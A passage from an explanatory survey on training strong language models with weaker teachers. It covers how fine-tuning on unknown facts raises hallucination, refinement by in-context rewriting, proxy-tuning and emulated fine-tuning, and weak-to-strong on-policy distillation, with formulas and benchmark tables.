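After 50 training passes over unknown facts, the model got almost half of the highly known test questions wrong. All the training answers were true, so these errors can't come from copying false ones.

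The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed datasets, it reached its best test score after learning most of the known facts and only a few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts made almost no difference at that point, but a large one after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to these runs:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 · (known facts learned / all training facts) − 8.3 · (unknown facts learned / all training facts)

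If half of the training facts are unknown to the model, learning all of them lowers its score by about 4 points. Its score also fell on kinds of questions that were absent from the training data, which supports the idea that the model had learned to answer even when it didn't know the answer.

A weak teacher's mistakes, unlike these unknown facts, are false, and many contradict something the student knows. Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because a model might treat them differently from real ones. Still, if false answers are also slow to learn, a short training run may teach the format without most of a teacher's errors.

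One of their experiments also tested withholding answers. They took a dataset in which the model already knew half the facts and changed the answers for the other half to "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, or about 36% of all questions. Trained on the original answers, it answered every question and got 43% right. The refusals made its answers more reliable, but it must have declined some questions that it could have answered, even though the researchers had chosen the refusals to match what it didn't know. A less knowledgeable teacher's refusals would match that far less well.

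Other experiments support the same conclusion. Gekhman and colleagues cite one by Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in which models trained on well-known facts were more accurate than models trained on obscure ones. In another, by Lin and colleagues (2024), a model was less factual after training on answers from a version with access to retrieved documents than after training on answers from the pretrained model alone. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Sun and colleagues (2025) in which newly learned answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts. It also notes that earlier studies mostly used short questions answered from memory. The evidence is therefore weaker for the long answers in ordinary instruction tuning, and Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model.

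On this evidence, a teacher that knows less than its student has one advantage, because its correct answers will seldom be new to the student, but those answers may also be too easy. A model trained only on highly known facts answered 60.1% of the maybe known test questions correctly, compared with 69.9% after training on maybe known facts. A weak teacher is most likely to be right about the facts that everyone knows, so its demonstrations may give the student little practice in recalling harder ones.

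## Taking the format from the weak model and the content from the strong one

A developer can use a weak teacher's answers just to show the desired kind of answer and have the strong model supply the content, rather than training the strong model on those answers as written. Several methods do this, but they can work only to the extent that format can be separated from content.

### Having the strong model rewrite the answers

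Somerstep and colleagues propose refinement by in-context learning, in which the strong model picks up the format from examples in its prompt. It has three steps:

1. Choose a few weak demonstrations as examples and set the rest aside.
2. For each remaining instruction, give the strong model the examples followed by the instruction, and have it write a new answer. Leave out the weak teacher's own answer to that instruction.
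3. Fine-tune the strong model on the new answers.

In the pirate experiment, the weak teachers answered 100 questions, and each prompt contained five of their answers. Given pirate answers to other questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered the question about Billy the Kid in much the same voice as Falcon-7B, but correctly named the actor as Paul Newman instead of John Wayne. It picked up the voice from the examples, but the actor's name came from its earlier training.

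The mixture model that explains the harm of weak training also explains why rewriting helps. In that model, fine-tuning on weak answers blends the teacher's coefficients into the strong model's. Examples in a prompt change only the weight that the strong model gives to each concept, and it still answers with its own coefficients. Theorem 4.3 bounds the expected error of a student trained on m rewritten answers, with n examples in each prompt. Up to a constant factor,

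error ≤ dσ²/m + Σ (αₖ/α*) e^(−nρ)

Here d is the number of coefficients per concept, σ² is the noise in the strong model's answers, and α* is the strong model's original weight on the desired concept. The sum runs over the other concepts. The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of rewritten answers grows. The second term reflects the chance that the strong model settles on the wrong concept, and it shrinks exponentially with the number of examples in the prompt.

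For a teacher with systematic errors, ρ = c²/(36σ²), where c again measures how well the teacher's coefficients match the correct ones. If c is halved, the prompt therefore needs four times as many examples for the same effect. The teacher's errors make the format harder to recognise, but they don't end up in the rewritten answers.

The theorem makes two strong assumptions: that the strong model treats the examples as independent, and that the teacher's errors never make its answers resemble some other concept. A real teacher could violate the second assumption by making one kind of mistake so consistently that it looks like part of the format.

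These are GPT-4o-mini's scores out of 10 after training with refinement and with two alternatives:

| Teacher and method | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA voice | AlpacaEval 2 content | AlpacaEval 2 voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, refinement | 7.33 | 7.99 | 8.08 | 6.71 |
| Llama-2-7B, bootstrapping | 3.79 | 8.42 | 6.14 | 8.65 |
| Llama-2-7B, own answers added | 7.92 | 2.38 | 8.58 | 2.42 |
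| Gemma 2B, refinement | 7.07 | 7.70 | 8.12 | 6.26 |
| Mistral-7B, refinement | 7.07 | 7.85 | 8.26 | 5.74 |
| Falcon-7B, refinement | 7.58 | 5.70 | 8.20 | 4.10 |

Bootstrapping is the two-step training through GPT-3.5-Turbo. Adding the student's own answers replaced the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, which requires access to GPT-4o-mini's parameters. With Llama-2-7B as the teacher, only refinement scores well on both content and voice.

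The content scores after refinement hardly depend on the teacher. On TruthfulQA they range from 7.07 to 7.58, compared with 2.88 to 5.29 for bootstrapping. This is good evidence that the content comes from the strong model. The voice depends on the teacher, and it is weaker on AlpacaEval 2 with all four teachers.

Somerstep and colleagues also tried a variant that keeps the weak answers out of the final prompt. The strong model first reads some of them and describes their style in one sentence, then answers the questions in that style. They report that this method improves style scores. It also separates format from content better, since a one-sentence description of a style has little room for false facts.

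### Where rewriting falls short

In the experiment with false biographies, every example misreported a woman's achievements, so the mistakes looked like a pattern. When the strong model had to infer what values the biographies expressed, it picked up harmful ideas about women. Somerstep and colleagues therefore gave the model each biography separately and told it to improve the text.

After training on the improved biographies, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 9.03 out of 10 for accuracy, slightly higher than before any training. Training on the false biographies had lowered its score. It also chose a woman for 96% of its stories after training on the improved biographies, so it had learned the intended pattern without losing accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's results were similar, with an accuracy of 8.77 and women in 98% of its stories.

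Some errors survived the rewriting. One biography described Judith Love Cohen, an aerospace engineer, as a marine biologist whose evacuation system saved the crew of a ship called Arctic Explorer 13. The improved version corrected her profession but still included the ship, which was invented.

A strong model can also go wrong when a weaker one contributes to its reasoning. In *Allspark*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a 4-billion-parameter model take turns extending the same chain of reasoning, with the larger model writing the final answer. On 128 maths questions, the larger model scored 96.9% by itself, 93.0% with the untrained small model and 89.8% with a small model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. When they trained the small model specifically to help a partner, the pair scored 96.1%, only one question fewer than the larger model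 by itself. The larger losses suggest that a strong model doesn't reliably ignore bad reasoning it is given.

Maths is a harder case for refinement, because the steps of a solution also determine whether it is right. With two or three weak solutions in the prompt, refinement improved GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K and MATH, where direct training on weak solutions had failed. GPT-4o-mini also did better with refinement than with direct training, but its gains over the original model were limited. A model that already sets out its solutions well presumably has little format left to learn, so refinement mostly trains it on its own solutions. Kim and colleagues' base model likewise gained little from training on its own correct solutions.

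The follow-up by the same group, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, proves that refinement generally leaves an error that more rewritten answers can't remove. Suppose the examples lead the strong model to use the pirate voice 90% of the time. Then one rewritten answer in ten is in its ordinary voice, no matter how many answers are collected. The error in the second term of Theorem 4.3 likewise shrinks only with more examples in the prompt.

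The follow-up also tested a more selective procedure on GPT-4o-mini. The researchers assumed that the strong model already used both the desired persona and an undesired one. They clustered its answers by similarity, found the cluster closest to the weak answers, and fine-tuned the strong model on that cluster. The strong model therefore wrote every training answer, and the weak answers only helped to select them. The strong model learned the persona with no loss of accuracy, whereas refinement preserved accuracy but only partly transferred the persona.

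This approach works only if the strong model already produces the desired format some of the time. The researchers consider their general procedure idealised and perhaps impractical for tasks such as maths. On GSM8K, they found that training on refined solutions worked better than training on weak ones but worse than training on solutions from a more capable model.

The strong models in these refinement experiments were already tuned. For a base model, refinement would mean giving it a URIAL-style prompt with a weak teacher's answers as the examples, then training on the results. A handful of examples may be enough, so a person could often write better ones than the weak teacher.

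### Adding a small model's tuning to a large model

A small tuned model can also guide a large base model without writing any demonstrations. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, compare a small tuned model with its own base model and apply the difference to a larger base model. They call this emulated fine-tuning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, use the same formula and call it proxy-tuning. For each possible next token v,

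log p(v) = log p_large(v) + log p_tuned(v) − log p_untuned(v) + constant

where p_large is the large base model's probability, and p_tuned and p_untuned are the small model's probabilities after and before tuning. The constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The large model's parameters don't change, and all three models run together to produce each token.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. He was born in Paris in 1955. With invented numbers and only three possible tokens, the calculation might look like this:

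| Next token | Large base | Small untuned | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ untuned | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 60% | 50% | 5% | 0.1 | 7% |
| Paris | 36% | 20% | 38% | 1.9 | 83% |
| New York | 4% | 30% | 57% | 1.9 | 9% |

The large base model gives the right city a higher probability than the wrong one, but it is more likely to answer with the year. The small tuned model is more likely to answer with a place, but it favours the wrong city. The ratio between the two cities' probabilities was the same before tuning, so this error cancels when the small tuned model is compared with its untuned version. Only the preference for a place remains, and adding it to the large model produces the right answer.

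Errors cancel here as they do in preference training on pairs of weak answers, but errors that the tuning itself introduced remain. If tuning had left the small model with 19% for Paris and 76% for New York, the combined probability would fall from 83% to 68% for Paris and rise to 20% for New York.

### How much carries over

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Replacing the small tuned model with the large tuned one improved factual accuracy, and adding the small model's tuning to the large base model gave nearly 70% of that improvement. The reverse combination, a small base model with the large model's tuning, mainly improved helpfulness.

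This fits the idea that facts come mainly from pretraining, but it also means small-scale tuning loses some helpfulness. The factual ratings are only a rough guide, because GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any factual error just 61% of the time. When the researchers carefully checked 30 of the disagreements, GPT-4 was right in 77%.

Liu and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-chat to guide the base version of Llama-2-70B. The table shows win rates on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, and the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative:

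| Model | AlpacaFarm | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small tuned model (7B) | 82.5 | 23.0 | 81.3 |
| Large base model (70B) | 3.7 | 9.6 | 53.9 |
| Large base model guided by the small one | 88.0 | 32.0 | 85.1 |
| Large model's own tuned version | 90.4 | 51.8 | 79.6 |

The guided model outperformed its small guide on all three tests. Liu and colleagues report that it closed 88% of the gap between the large base model and its tuned version, averaged over five measures. On TruthfulQA it beat the tuned version, mainly because more of its answers were true. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the base model's parameters unchanged may preserve more of its knowledge.

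The average combines very different results. Proxy-tuning closed 97% of the gap on AlpacaFarm but only 53% on GSM8K, so a small model's tuning was a much better substitute in conversation than in maths. The gap was also wider to begin with because the large base model answered without any examples in its prompt. With the URIAL prompt alone, the same base model had scored slightly higher than its tuned version in GPT-4's grades.

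Liu and colleagues also examined which tokens the method changed in Llama-2-13B's maths solutions. The method raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 13 percentage points on the left-hand side of equations, which sets out the calculation, and 6 points on the right-hand side, which gives the result. The small model's tuning therefore affected the approach to a problem more than the arithmetic.

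Very specific formats carry over too. When the researchers tuned the small model on GSM8K's own solutions, more than 99.7% of the guided models' solutions ended as GSM8K's do, with four hash marks and an answer.

The difference between the two small models, however, includes everything the tuning changed, not just the format. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on recent news articles and used it to guide GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about the news. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the small model scored only 37.2%. The small model contributed recent facts, and false claims could presumably carry over the same way.

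The method works less well when tuning has added a lot of new content. When a 7-billion-parameter model trained heavily on code guided Llama-2-70B, the larger model solved 70.7% of the tasks in one programming test, barely more than the guide's 68.9%. On a second test it scored 50.6%, below the guide's 53.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that extra general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised in a domain.

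Rare tokens cause another problem. If the large base model gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the small one gives it 0.000001, the formula multiplies the small tuned model's probability for that token by 1,000, even though the token is unlikely under both base models. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring this multiplier for tokens to which the small tuned model gave a low probability. The mildest setting reduced factual errors slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but stricter ones increased them to about 0.35.

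### Training the strong model on its own answers

Running three models for every answer is inconvenient, and in 2026 several groups built the difference into the strong model's training. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists three such methods, developed independently. All three use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and other models supply a training signal for every token. In the ordinary form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities at each point in those answers.

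A weak teacher can make a student worse even when the student writes the answers. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, trained a 7-billion-parameter R1 student this way with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The student's score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7% to about 50%, close to the teacher's 51.3%.

Their alternative, Direct-OPD, rewards a token according to how much reinforcement learning had changed its probability in the teacher:

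reward(v) = log p_after(v) − log p_before(v)

A penalty of strength α keeps the student close to its starting point. In the ideal case, training leads the student to give an answer y a probability proportional to

p_student(y) · [p_after(y) / p_before(y)]^(1/α)

With α = 1, this is the formula for emulated fine-tuning, applied to whole answers. In practice, the method credits each token only with its immediate reward and considers only tokens that the student already finds likely. This should limit the problem with rare tokens. The teacher in these results is a 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student before and after further reinforcement learning:

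| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, before and after reinforcement learning | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before and after Direct-OPD | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1 student (7B), before and after Direct-OPD | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, before and after Direct-OPD | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The first student started slightly below the teacher's final score, so the other two are better tests of a weak teacher. Both improved, including Qwen3-4B, which already scored more than 20 points above the teacher. So the teacher that had made the 7-billion-parameter student worse improved it once the signal left out what the teacher had been like before reinforcement learning.

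A much better teacher hardly changed the result. Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that scored 72.5% on AIME 2024. This teacher had gained 10.7 points from reinforcement learning, while the first had gained 22.8. With the new teacher, Qwen3-1.7B rose to 59.0% and the 7-billion-parameter student to 61.2%. This suggests that what a teacher learned during reinforcement learning matters more than how good it is overall.

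Direct-OPD also needs little compute. Training Qwen3-1.7B took about four hours on eight GPUs, while another group needed 32 GPUs for at least a week to get a comparable result by running reinforcement learning directly on that model. The theory behind the method is less secure. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) points out that the difference in log-probabilities matches the original reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, only if the teacher has reached an idealised optimum.

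Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, add the difference to the strong model's original scores to create a target, then train the student to match that target on its own answers. Their method is called W2S-OPD. The student was Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off. These are average scores on four maths contests and three programming tests:

| Model | Maths | Programming |
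|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0 | 57.6 |
| 4B model after reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 61.5 |
| Student after SFT with that 4B model as teacher | 45.7 | 59.7 |
| Student after ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5 | 58.7 |
| Student after W2S-OPD, using the change in the 4B model | 51.8 | 60.9 |
| Student after W2S-OPD, using the 4B model minus a 0.6B one | 23.0 | 58.8 |

The 4-billion-parameter model was smaller than the student but much better at maths after reinforcement learning, so most of these gains came from a stronger teacher. Only the last row tests weak teachers. It uses the difference between two models without reinforcement learning, which scored 14.9 and 1.7 on maths, both below the student. The student still gained 6 points in maths and about 1 in programming.

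The maths gain was uneven, with 11.1 points on one contest and 1.4 on another. Some of it may have come from recovering reasoning that the student could already do in its other mode. Yu and colleagues found that the change from reinforcement learning put more weight on planning and monitoring a solution, while the difference in size put more on the solving steps. The method therefore carries over a way of working, which is partly format and partly content.

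A third method, OPD², also starts from the difference between a teacher and its base model. According to *WDL-OPD* (2026), it keeps only the updates that push in the same direction as ordinary on-policy distillation.

Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD used students that were already tuned, and the gains were in maths and programming. Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning are more relevant to making an assistant from a base model, but they don't train the strong model itself. All of these methods need token probabilities from the weak models. A developer who has only a collection of a weak chatbot's answers can't calculate those probabilities, but can still have the strong model rewrite the answers.
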